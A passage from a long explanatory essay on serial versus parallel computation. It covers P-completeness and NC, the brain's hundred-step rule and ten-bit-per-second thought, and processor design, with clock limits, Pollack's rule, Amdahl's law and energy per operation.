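The problems in P most likely to lie outside NC are the P-complete ones. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If even one P-complete problem were in NC, then NC would equal P.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates given the values of its inputs. A serial machine evaluates the gates one by one, so a million gates take about a million steps. A parallel machine can evaluate a whole level at a time, but that doesn't help much if the circuit is hundreds of thousands of levels deep. The problem is P-complete because a circuit can simulate any program that runs in polynomial time. One layer of gates represents the computer's memory at a given moment, the next layer computes the memory one step later, and so on to the end of the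 run. A general method for making circuits shallower would therefore also reduce the number of sequential steps needed to run any such program.

As far as the public record goes, NC ≠ P is still unproved, although AI systems settled many other open questions in 2026. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. The theory results include the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find near-best solutions, and L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to programs with very little memory. The theory titles in Fortnow's index of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), include nothing on NC versus P. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. That result concerns polynomials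 that are hard to compute at any depth, so it does not settle whether deep computations have shallow equivalents. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that P ≠ NP itself was still open on 3 December, with "no good approaches" to it.

The known lower bounds on how many gates general circuits need are very weak. An OpenAI model proved in November that checking whether all items in a list are different takes a number of gates that grows like *n* times a power of log *n*. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all earlier bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to *n*. Showing that a problem lies outside NC would mean proving that shallow circuits for it need more gates than *any* fixed power of *n*.

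Expert belief is still decent evidence for NC ≠ P, but this year's results are a reason for less confidence. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, that solving a standard logic problem called 3SAT takes exponentially many steps, was a common working assumption until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, then raised it to 96 after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he describes another October result, on building quantum operations, as the opposite of what most of his colleagues expected.

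Even a proof that NC ≠ P would not establish the second premise in the form the cost argument needs, because a problem can be in NC even if its shallow solution takes far more work than its serial one. One example is bipartite matching, the problem of deciding whether, say, 10,000 men and 10,000 women can all pair off with willing partners. Five researchers showed in June 2026 that this problem is in NC, which had been an open question since the 1980s. Their method builds on a randomised one from that decade that relies on inverting a matrix. If each person has ten willing partners, a classic serial method needs on the order of 10 million steps. Inverting a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix takes around 10¹² steps by the schoolbook method, and on the order of a billion even with the much faster methods that OpenAI's model found this year. On these rough counts, the shallow solution takes between a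 hundred and a hundred thousand times as much work as the serial one. A gap of that size would be enough for the cost argument, and it would remain even if NC turned out to equal P.

The label "inherently serial" can also make a problem sound less parallel than it is. Liu and colleagues apply it to Rule 110, a row of on/off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's state many steps later is P-complete. Yet running 1,000 cells for 1,000 steps takes a million updates with a depth of only 1,000, because all the cells can be updated at once in each step. A thousand slow units can therefore share the updates with no extra work, provided they have time for 1,000 steps. P-completeness makes it unlikely that anyone can cut those steps to a few dozen or a few hundred with as little total work.

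### Speeding up any program

Some methods speed up every serial program, given enough hardware. One extends pointer jumping, the method that the people with telephones used on the trail of clues. A program with 30 bits of memory has only 2³⁰ possible states, about a billion. If a person at each state holds a note of the state that follows it, each round of calls doubles how far ahead the notes point, so a billion-step run takes thirty rounds and about 32 billion calls.

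A 32-fold increase in work is manageable, and it can be worthwhile if the finished notes are used many times, since they give the answer for every possible starting state. But every extra bit of memory doubles the number of people needed. A program with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe.

Programs that need less memory are easier to speed up in this way, so some theorems about memory also have consequences for depth. One of the October results in Fortnow's index is a way to simulate *T* steps of a simple computer with a single memory tape using only about *T*^(2/5) memory. For 10 billion steps, that is about 10,000 bits, leaving aside constant factors. Pointer jumping over all the states of such a memory takes about 10,000 rounds, a millionfold saving in time, but it needs about 2^(10,000) processors,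 a number with more than 3,000 digits.

For circuits, Michael Paterson and Leslie Valiant proved in 1976 that any circuit with *T* gates has an equivalent with depth of order *T*/log *T*. For a million gates, this divides the depth by about twenty, again with an exponential increase in size. These theorems rule out the strongest reading of "inherently serial", that extra hardware can never shorten some computations. But they require so much hardware that they don't weaken the cost argument.

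### Typical cases and rough answers

Complexity classes describe the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most practical instances of a problem that is inherently serial in general. Linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, is P-complete. Yet the interior-point methods in many commercial solvers typically finish in a few dozen rounds, even with very many variables. Each round consists mostly of solving linear equations, which parallelises well.

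Typical instances can be shallower than they look. One example is a chain of gates in which each gate is an AND or an OR at random and combines the previous result with a fresh random bit. An AND gate with a 0 outputs 0 whatever the previous result was, and an OR gate with a 1 outputs 1, so on average half of the gates don't depend on anything earlier in the chain. The last twenty gates and their random bits therefore determine the final output in all but about one case in a million, however long the chain is.

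Approximation can also remove depth. Liu and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. To judge a decision exactly, the program may have to follow its consequences indefinitely. But if each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, and rewards are of similar size, everything after the first 44 steps contributes less than 1 per cent of the total, so the program can stop there.

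Nearly every starting number appears to be as hard for repeated squaring as the worst one, which is why cryptographers can rely on it. A single wrong digit early in the chain also leads to an unrelated number at the end, so approximating the early steps doesn't work.

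## Which mental tasks need many steps in sequence

The cost argument depends on there being chains of steps, like repeated squaring, that nobody knows how to shorten without an impractical amount of computation. It also requires that the brain spend much of its effort on tasks that would take less computation if done in a longer chain of steps. A simple calculation from the speed of neurons gives an upper limit on how long the brain's own chains can be.

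### The hundred-step rule

People can recognise a face or a spoken word in about half a second. A neuron needs around five milliseconds to gather its inputs, fire and affect the next neuron. At most about a hundred neurons can therefore act one after another between seeing a face and recognising it, however many act side by side. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made essentially this calculation in 1982, and it became known as the hundred-step rule. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called the number of steps in intelligent activity "remarkably small". The number may be smaller still for vision, as *Artificial Stupidity* gives up to 100 milliseconds for the brain to process a complex image, enough for about twenty steps.

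The rule limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence, but billions of neurons can work in parallel at each step. This parallel work is also limited. Feldman pointed out that the brain has only about 10¹¹ units, and that each connects to a tiny fraction of the others. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* gives an example from vision. The brain cannot have a separate unit for every line that joins two points on the retina, because a million points make 500 billion pairs, about six times the number of neurons in the brain.

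Clever coding can greatly reduce the number of units needed. If only a line's angle and position matter, and not where it ends, a thousand angles and a thousand distances from the centre describe nearly all the lines, so a million units are enough. The brain may therefore need little extra work to make up for its lack of depth on such tasks. It could still do thousands of times the minimum work on a small problem, but the exponential growth described in complexity theory would require more neurons than a brain can hold unless the input were tiny.

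Supporters of neural networks used the hundred-step rule against symbolic AI programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols and typically took far more than a hundred steps. In lecture notes, the philosopher Ron Mallon raises two objections. One is that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Pressing a "print" button is one step for the user, but the computer then has to print every letter. The other is that symbolic systems can also work in parallel, so the rule gives no reason to prefer neural networks.

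Both objections succeed against that use of the rule, but they barely loosen the limit on depth. A neuron does more in one step than a simple gate does. By Luo's figures, it combines about a thousand inputs. Adding a thousand numbers in pairs takes ten steps in sequence, so a hundred neural steps might equal a thousand sequential additions. But a 3 GHz processor goes through 1.5 billion clock cycles in the same half second. Even if each neural step counted as a hundred, the processor would have more than 100,000 times as many steps. And a parallel symbolic program can model what the brain does in half a second only if its longest chain of sequential steps is just as short.

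The rule supports only half of the third premise, since it does not show that the brain does extra work to make up for its slowness. Brains recognise faces, so the task must have a shallow solution that is narrow enough for a brain to carry out. Nobody knows whether a deeper solution would take less work, as it does when searching an alphabetical list, or would save nothing, as when adding up a million numbers.

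Hard images seem to need a few more steps than easy ones. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compares an artificial network that can keep working on an image for extra time steps with people who sorted the same 10,000 small photographs. Images that took the network longer also tended to take people longer, with a modest rank correlation of 0.3. People typically took one to two seconds, but they spent much of that time finding the right one of ten labels and clicking on it. The extra processing in the brain is probably a few more passes through the same circuits, not thousands of steps.

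### Multiplying and seeing

Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 digit products and about as many additions. Someone with pencil and paper who does one of these a second finishes in about 13 minutes. Yudkowsky's crude estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, which comes to about 8 × 10¹⁸ in that time. A computer processor does the multiplication in a few nanoseconds.

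Seeing and moving, by contrast, take many operations but few steps in sequence. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but struggled to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. Machines now recognise everyday objects well, usually by doing many operations in parallel and few in sequence, as the brain does. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, uses about four billion multiplications per picture, arranged in fifty layers. That is five million times as many operations as the twenty-digit multiplication takes on paper, but in a much shorter sequence.

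Depth explains only part of this contrast. Multiplication does not have to be deep, since the digit products do not depend on each other. People turn it into a chain of 800 steps because they cannot keep the intermediate results in working memory, which holds only about seven items by the classic estimate that *Artificial Stupidity* cites. The steps also have to be exact. Someone who makes one slip per thousand steps will get fewer than half of these multiplications right, and someone who makes one per hundred will get about one in three thousand right.

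Even remembering an exact quantity seems to depend on a learned tool. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes research on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. The Pirahã can match large sets of objects one to one without error, but they fail when they have to remember the quantity.

Evolution explains much of the rest. According to Xie and Alanwar, about half of the human cortex serves the senses and movement, and visual cortex alone takes up 27 per cent. Written arithmetic is far too recent for evolution to have devoted cortex to it in the same way. Mechanical desk calculators, by contrast, were built for arithmetic and kept every digit exactly, so they beat people at multiplication even though their gears moved more slowly than neurons can fire.

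Practice also reduces the number of sequential steps a task needs. A child who has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 no longer has to add up seven eights, which trades storage for steps as Byrnes's sine table does. The table for single digits has 100 entries, but one for two-digit numbers would have 10,000 and one for twenty-digit numbers 10⁴⁰, so people soon have to go back to calculating step by step. Chess masters similarly recognise familiar groups of pieces that novices have to work out. In these cases the brain does use memory to make up for slow steps, as the third premise requires. But a hundred products take little memory, and a machine might well store them too.

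### One thought at a time

Slow deliberation resembles a serial program more closely than seeing does. Zheng and Meister measured its pace by counting how many different outcomes a person could have produced, converting that number into bits and dividing by the time taken. A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so memorising one arrangement takes in 65 bits. A record-holding blindfold solver inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. Similar sums for other tasks give these rates:

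| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 seconds | 17.7 |

Reading and object naming have higher rates, about 30 to 50 bits a second, so ten bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The measure also leaves out anything that does not affect the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out, pressing the same key slightly harder adds no information because it does not change the text.

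Zheng and Meister base their much higher figure for the senses on vision. Each of the six million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits a second. Together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times the rate of behaviour. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits a second, the same as the rate of a whole person's behaviour.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the count omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a far higher rate. He still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski went further in a published comment, where they argued that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system.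 If so, the figure of ten bits a second covers a small part of what the brain does.

That part seems to run one task at a time. When people face two tasks at once, they have to delay the second. At a party they follow only one conversation, although their ears process many frequencies in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and called their inability to do so "a deep mystery". Zheng and Meister discuss one possible explanation, which is that the first brains evolved to steer an animal towards food. An animal is in only one place and can make only one movement at a time, so it would have had no use for parallel plans.

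Conscious thought is therefore a chain of slow steps, but each step may involve a lot of parallel work, and the bit rate doesn't show how much of that work the task needs. If 10¹⁴ spikes reach the brain's synapses every second (the middle of Carlsmith's range) and Kasparov considered two moves a second, each move took up to 5 × 10¹³ spikes. If every move needs all that pattern recognition, a fast processor would have to do the same work. But if a step is as simple as carrying a digit, almost all the brain's activity during that step is irrelevant to the task.

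Zheng and Meister also estimate that the brain's synapses can store up to about 50 terabytes. A person's genes and a hundred years of learning at ten bits a second would supply only about 5 gigabytes, some ten thousand times less. Large tables of precomputed answers would use up spare capacity, but so would wasteful learning rules or heavy redundancy, the explanations they mention. The 5 gigabytes also leave out anything that people might absorb without noticing. The surplus suggests that the brain is wasteful with storage, but it doesn't show that a lack of depth is the reason.

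### Time, paper and other people

People can carry out deep computations by taking longer. At a hundred neural steps a second, an hour allows 360,000 in sequence. Memory then becomes the obstacle, and writing removes much of that obstacle by preserving every intermediate result exactly. Almost any patient adult could do the twenty-digit multiplication on paper, though few could finish it in their heads. A language model's chain of thought adds depth in a similar way.

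Notation lets one step stand for many. Xie and Alanwar cite an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics in which definitions build on earlier definitions. The length of a definition written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers beneath it, but stays about the same if the definition refers to earlier ones by name. A mathematician can likewise use a theorem without repeating its proof. Calculators and computers carry out the long sequences of steps in a task outside the brain, so a person with a laptop is already a rough version of Byrnes's mixed machine.

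None of these methods involves the extra parallel work that the third premise describes. The brain takes longer, and it keeps running at nearly full power while the person writes down one digit after another. A narrow machine, like the desk calculators, can avoid that waste even if it is slow.

Adding people to a problem adds parallel computation, and a 1999 chess game is a rough test of how well that works. Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars and another master advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The voters together had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov, and Yudkowsky took their loss as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently. They could not copy a skill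 or a half-finished analysis to one another, and had to rebuild each other's ideas from words.

Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's forum during the game, which "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". *Kasparov versus the World* confirms that he used the team's public discussions extensively. It also stresses that the team played far better than anyone would have expected of its individual members. The former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier world team, so how the players organised themselves may have mattered as much as their number.

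Even without the forum, the game would be weak evidence about serial hardware. Most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov, and his neurons were no faster than theirs. It was also only one game. At most, it shows that many minds communicating slowly can lose to a single better one.

Yudkowsky saw a similar pattern in science, where an extra decade seemed to him far more valuable than extra researchers. He considered whether this was because discoveries have to build on each other in sequence, but thought the failings of scientific institutions were a more likely cause.

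### How much of the brain's work a serial method could replace

The half of the cortex that handles the senses and movement mostly performs many operations in parallel and few in sequence. Nobody has found an algorithm with many sequential steps that does this work with much less computation, and Byrnes's thousand-step method for processing images is hypothetical. Much of the remaining cortex retrieves memories and understands speech and sentences. People do all of these within about a second, so the hundred-step rule applies to them too. The best candidates for replacement by serial algorithms are exact arithmetic, formal reasoning, and planning that compares long sequences of actions. Even in planning, judging each position may take as much pattern recognition as finding the next one.

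If a serial method removes a fraction *f* of the brain's operations and adds negligible computation of its own, the total falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Removing half of the operations would only halve the total, and a tenfold reduction would require removing nine-tenths. If the work is spread evenly over the cortex, that nine-tenths would have to include much of seeing and moving. On this evidence, it seems plausible that a serial method could remove between a few per cent and a half, but this is a guess. A machine that did only office work could leave out walking and most of vision, but it would then need less computation because it did less, not because it did the same things serially.

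Nobody has measured what share of the brain's work needs many steps in sequence, partly because there is no agreed way to divide up that work. The area of cortex a task uses is a poor measure of how many operations it takes. The cerebellum, which lies outside the cortex and is best known for its role in movement, has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but uses a much smaller share of its energy. The same tissue also serves many tasks. Yudkowsky supposed that Kasparov used visual cortex, the temporal lobe and the cerebellum to play chess. A brain scan shows only where activity rises slightly above a high background, not which operations the game required.

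A better map of the brain could reveal what algorithm it uses for a task, but the measurement also requires knowing the least work that any deeper algorithm could need. Complexity theory can rarely establish that minimum, even for simple problems. Researchers can train artificial networks of different depths to the same level of skill and compare how many operations each uses, but they cannot do the equivalent experiment of giving a brain more steps per second and measuring how many fewer neurons it needs.

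## How a chip with billions of transistors runs a serial program

The fourth premise of the cost argument is that chips run deep computations fast and cheaply. Clock rates establish that they are fast. Whether they are cheap is harder to judge, because everything on a chip happens in parallel unless its designers prevent it. A serial program is an order of events that the designers impose on the transistors, and running it quickly takes a lot of hardware working in parallel, which uses silicon and power.

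### From transistor to adder

In each transistor, the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. Four transistors make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Designers can build all other logic out of NAND gates. A gate responds to a change in its inputs in about ten trillionths of a second, whether or not any other part of the chip is ready for the result.

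The clock keeps the program's steps in order. At each tick, small storage circuits called registers capture the values at their inputs and hold them until the next tick. The gates between the registers have one clock cycle to settle. At 5 GHz a cycle lasts 200 trillionths of a second, so a signal can pass through perhaps twenty gates in a row.

That is too few for adding by the method taught in school. In a sum like 999,999 + 1, a carry travels from the last column to the first. A ripple-carry adder, which works this way, has a longest path of 127 gates for two 64-bit numbers, so it would take more than six cycles.

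Carry-lookahead adders shorten the path. Each column can work out at once whether it produces a carry by itself (in decimal, its digits add up to ten or more) and whether it would pass on a carry from its neighbour (they add up to exactly nine). If *g* and *p* stand for these two facts and *c* for the incoming carry, the outgoing carry is *g* OR (*p* AND *c*). This has the same form as the savings account's *ax* + *b*, with AND for multiplication and OR for addition, so two neighbouring columns merge into one in the same way:

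*g* = *g*₂ OR (*p*₂ AND *g*₁), *p* = *p*₂ AND *p*₁.

Six rounds of merging cover all 64 columns. Designs differ in how many merges they do at once:

| Adder for two 64-bit numbers | Gates | Gates on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 317 | 127 |
| Brent–Kung | 488 | 22 |
| Kogge–Stone | 1,091 | 14 |

The counts are for gates with two inputs and ignore the wires, which take up much of the space in the last design. The Brent in the second row is Richard Brent, of Brent's theorem. The fastest design uses 3.4 times as many gates as the slowest, and its path is a ninth as long. So a programmer's single serial step is already carried out by many gates working in parallel, with a short path through them, and the extra hardware costs little at this level.

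### One instruction from start to finish

A program reaches the chip as a list of instructions. Each is a number that encodes something like "add register 3 to register 7". The part of a processor that runs such a list is a core, and a simple core handles an addition in five stages:

1. It fetches the instruction from memory, at the address in a register called the program counter.
2. Decoding circuits turn the number into control signals.
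3. The core reads the two values from their registers.
4. The adder adds them.
5. The core writes the result back to a register.

The program counter then moves on to the next address, unless the instruction was a branch, which can send it elsewhere in the program.

The addition itself uses a tiny part of the energy spent on an instruction. In *Hardware Accelerators for DNNs*, Sentieys gives 91 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an instruction on a general-purpose processor and 0.05 picojoules for a 32-bit addition. Storing, fetching and decoding the instruction take about 38 of the 91 picojoules, and the registers take another 13. Lecture slides from MIT (2023) show a similar split for a simple embedded processor, where arithmetic takes 6 per cent of the energy, supplying instructions takes 42 per cent and supplying data takes 28 per cent.

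### Spending transistors on a single stream of instructions

If each instruction had to finish before the next could start, most of the core would be idle at any moment. *Pipelining* runs the stages like an assembly line. While one instruction is in the adder, the core decodes the next one and fetches the one after that. Each instruction still takes five cycles, but one can finish every cycle. If an instruction needs the result of the one just before it, extra wires carry the adder's output straight back to its input. Splitting the work into more stages leaves fewer gates between registers, which allows a faster clock. Current cores have well over ten stages.

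A *superscalar* core starts several instructions in the same cycle. It needs several adders, plus circuits that check whether any instruction in the group depends on another. A group of four has six pairs to check and a group of eight has 28, so the checking circuitry grows faster than the number of instructions.

Running instructions in the order the programmer wrote them often makes some wait unnecessarily. An *out-of-order* core keeps a window of pending instructions and runs each one as soon as its inputs are ready. It then records the results in the original order so the program behaves as written. AMD's Zen 5, a core design from 2024, can track 448 instructions at once and take in up to eight per cycle. In effect, the core sorts operations into levels as the program runs, much as in the proof of Brent's theorem, and turns a serial list back into a partly parallel computation.

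Branches complicate this because the core has to fetch the instructions after a branch long before the branch's outcome is available. A *branch predictor* guesses the outcome from a record of earlier branches, and the core continues along the guessed path. If the guess is wrong, the core discards that work and starts again from the branch. If one instruction in five is a branch and the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, it makes one mistake per hundred instructions. A core that starts four instructions per cycle and loses 15 cycles to each mistake can therefore waste the work of up to sixty instructions for every hundred useful ones. Machines that people think of as serial are constantly doing extra work in return for a shorter chain, which is the trade in the second premise.

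*Caches* are small, fast memories on the chip that hold copies of recently used data. Without them, a core would wait up to hundreds of cycles each time it needed something from main memory. Borkar and Chien (2011), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, estimated that a typical desktop chip of the time, with an area of 100 square millimetres and a power limit of 65 watts, had room for two cores with 25 million transistors each and 6 megabytes of cache. At the usual six transistors per bit, the cache alone takes about 300 million transistors, six times as many as the cores. This much cache fitted within the power limit because cache uses little power. By the same estimate, a chip with only cache would use less than 10 watts, and one with only logic would use almost 90.

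These techniques differ in how much energy they use. Borkar and Chien compared successive Intel designs, adjusting for differences in manufacturing process. Caches and simple pipelines made programs much faster without lowering performance per watt. Superscalar and out-of-order designs also made programs considerably faster, but they lowered performance per watt. The very deep pipelines of the Pentium 4 increased speed the least and reduced performance per watt the most, and Intel went back to shorter ones.

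### A chain of multiplications

None of this machinery helps much with a program that is one long chain of dependent steps. uops.info's *IMUL (R64, R64)*, a page of measurements for the instruction that multiplies two 64-bit whole numbers, gives a latency of three cycles on Zen 5. The core has three multipliers that can each start a new multiplication every cycle, so its throughput is three per cycle. At 5 GHz, a loop of a billion multiplications in which each needs the previous result takes 0.6 seconds, because it completes only one every three cycles. A loop of a billion independent multiplications takes 0.067 seconds, a ninth of the time.

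| A billion multiplications | Each needs the last result | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Nehalem (2008), one core at 3 GHz | 1.0 s | 0.33 s |
| AMD Zen 5 (2024), one core at 5 GHz | 0.6 s | 0.067 s |
| AMD Zen 5, sixteen cores at 5 GHz | 0.6 s | 0.004 s |

These figures are best cases. *Instruction tables*, a reference for programmers, notes that data missing from the cache can add many cycles. The latency stayed at three cycles over the sixteen years from Nehalem to Zen 5, so the chain gained only from the faster clock. The independent loop now runs five times as fast on one core and eighty times as fast on sixteen.

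A programmer can split some chains into independent ones, though not repeated squaring. If the loop multiplies a running product by a list of numbers from memory, the programmer can keep nine running products and combine them at the end. Nine multiplications are then always in progress, three in each multiplier, and the gap nearly disappears.

### Why serial speed stalled

An Intel 486 of the early 1990s ran at 66 MHz, and a Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.6 GHz, 55 times as fast. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors peak at around 6 GHz, less than double the Pentium 4's rate.

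Until about 2004, smaller transistors let designers raise clock speeds with almost no increase in power. Robert Dennard of IBM had worked out the rules in the early 1970s. Each generation shrinks a transistor's dimensions by 30 per cent, so twice as many fit in the same area and each switches about 1.4 times as fast. Designers also lower the supply voltage by 30 per cent. The energy of one switch is proportional to the capacitance, which shrinks with the transistor, times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.343 of its old value. With twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as fast, the new chip uses 2 × 1.4 × 0.343, or about 0.96, times as much power as the old one.

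Dennard scaling ended because designers could not keep lowering the voltage at the same rate. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. They eventually had to stop lowering that threshold, and the supply voltage then stopped falling at its old rate. With the supply voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 2 × 1.4 × 0.7 = 1.96, so continuing to scale chips in the old way would nearly double the power in each square millimetre every generation. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. By then, desktop and server chips had reached about 100 watts. Mark Horowitz of Stanford described this as the practical limit on heat, in a talk reported by Lipsky (2014) in *ISSCC Keynote*. The National Research Council concluded in *The Future of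 Computing Performance* (2011) that power had become the limiting constraint on the speed of single processors.

Raising the clock rate of an existing design takes disproportionately more power because a faster clock also needs a higher voltage. In *Thousand Core Chips*, Borkar gives the example of a core that runs at half its top frequency on 70% of the voltage and uses a quarter of the power. Four such cores use as much power as one at full speed and do twice as many operations, so each operation takes half the energy. Conversely, going from 5 to 10 GHz would quadruple the power, if the transistors could withstand the voltage.

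Designers could still make a core faster by making it bigger. Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, observed that each new Intel design since the 386 had taken two to three times the silicon area of the last one and run 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, according to EE Times' *Multicore gives more bang for the buck* (2007). Those speedups are close to the square roots of the increases in area, and Pollack's rule is that a core's performance grows with the square root of its transistor count. By this rule, a core ten times as fast needs a hundred times the transistors, or ten times as many for each operation it performs per second.

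Energy followed a similar curve for a while. Grochowski and Annavaram, in *Energy per Instruction Trends in Intel® Microprocessors*, removed the effect of better manufacturing from Intel's figures and found that power consumption grew as performance¹·⁷⁵. A late Pentium 4 ran a single program 7.9 times as fast as a 486 but used 38 times the power, so each instruction took almost five times the energy.

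Intel's Core Duo, a laptop chip with shorter pipelines and circuits that switched off when idle, is an exception in the same data. It was 7.7 times as fast as the 486 and used 8 times the power. Its energy per instruction was 11 nanojoules, against 10 for the 486 and 48 for the Pentium 4. Much of the Pentium 4's extra energy use therefore came from its particular design rather than from serial speed itself. But the Core Duo was a single improvement, and nobody has repeated it often enough to make fast cores in general energy-efficient.

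Because designers could not make clocks faster, they used the extra transistors to build more cores and wider ones. The Zen 5 chiplet has about 8 billion transistors for eight cores and their caches. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion, and its successor, Blackwell, has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon. Both run at around 2 GHz. Cerebras sells a chip the size of a dinner plate with 4 trillion transistors, according to a headline in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI hardware’ directory*.

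### One large core or many small ones

Pollack's rule favours many small cores for work that divides well, and Amdahl's law favours one large core for work that does not. Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl’s Law in the Multicore Era*, combined the two. In their model a chip has room for *n* small cores, and a designer can merge *r* of them into one larger core that is √*r* times as fast. A single core that fills the chip gives a speedup of √*n* over one small core, while *n* small cores give the speedup in Amdahl's law, which depends on the job's serial share *s*. Setting the two equal gives a simple rule. The single large core wins when

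*s* > 1/(√*n* + 1).

On a chip with room for 16 small cores, a single large core is faster than the 16 small ones if more than 20 per cent of the job is serial. The threshold falls to 5.9 per cent on a chip with room for 256 small cores, and to 3 per cent on one with room for 1,024.

A mixed chip, with one large core and many small ones, beats both. For a chip with room for 256, the model gives these speedups over a single small core:

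| Serial share of the job | One large core | 256 small cores | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 2 | 24 |
| 10% | 16 | 10 | 66 |
| 1% | 16 | 72 | 166 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 204 | 231 |

The mixed chip is essentially Byrnes's mixed machine. The large core should get nearly half of the silicon when a tenth of the work is serial, and about a sixth when a hundredth of it is.

The model assumes that the parallel part divides perfectly and that silicon is the only limited resource. It also assumes that the chip runs one job at a time, which favors large cores. Borkar compared 12 large cores with 144 small ones under the same power limit. Each small core was a twelfth the size of a large one and about a third as fast. The small cores did worse on a single application but overtook the large ones as more applications ran at once. The result for many applications applies to an AI company that serves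 many users at once, even if each user's job is a long chain of steps that must run in order.

### What one serial operation costs

Hill and Marty's small cores still run ordinary instructions, and they fetch and decode each one separately. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, uses each instruction for many arithmetic operations, so it does less fetching and decoding per operation. This is possible only if those operations don't wait for one another.

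The savings are large because the overhead is large. An addition takes 0.063 picojoules on a 28-nanometre chip, but executing an addition instruction on the ARM A-15, an out-of-order core for phones, takes over 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) cite these figures in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* and also measured a program that compares genes. One pass through its inner loop takes about 50 operations and 81 nanojoules on an Intel Xeon server processor, or 1.6 nanojoules per operation.

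Horowitz made the same point in 2014 with a table of energy figures that chip designers still quote. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reproduces the table and adds values for GPU instructions. Fetching and decoding one instruction and supplying its data takes about 30 picojoules of overhead. If the instruction does a single multiplication and addition on 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth of the overhead. If it multiplies small matrices, which takes 128 operations, the arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the overhead is about a quarter of that. The energy per operation, including overhead, drops from about 16 picojoules to about 1.1.

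| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit addition, arithmetic only | 0.1 | 45 nm |
| 16-bit multiplication, arithmetic only | 1.1 | 45 nm |
| Reading 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 | 45 nm |
| GPU instruction with one multiplication and addition | 31.5 | 45 nm |
| Addition instruction on an ARM A-15 | 250 | 28 nm |
| Average operation in the gene program on a Xeon | 1,600 | 14 nm |
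| 16-bit operation on an H100 at peak rate | 0.7 | 5 nm |

The last row divides the H100's 700 watts by its 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it includes the energy used by everything on the chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that the arithmetic itself now takes about 0.15 picojoules. Newer processes have lowered the older figures, but not by much. Google updated Horowitz's table to 7 nanometres and found an average improvement of 2.6 times over 45 nanometres, according to a summary by the software company Cadence.

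Google's own AI chips take the same idea further. The first had 65,536 multipliers, over a hundred times as many as a contemporary CPU, but ran at only 700 MHz, according to the slides for *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. The multipliers form a 256-by-256 grid and pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Jouppi says that this lets the chip use each number fetched from memory more than a hundred times and cuts the overhead per operation by a factor of more than ten.

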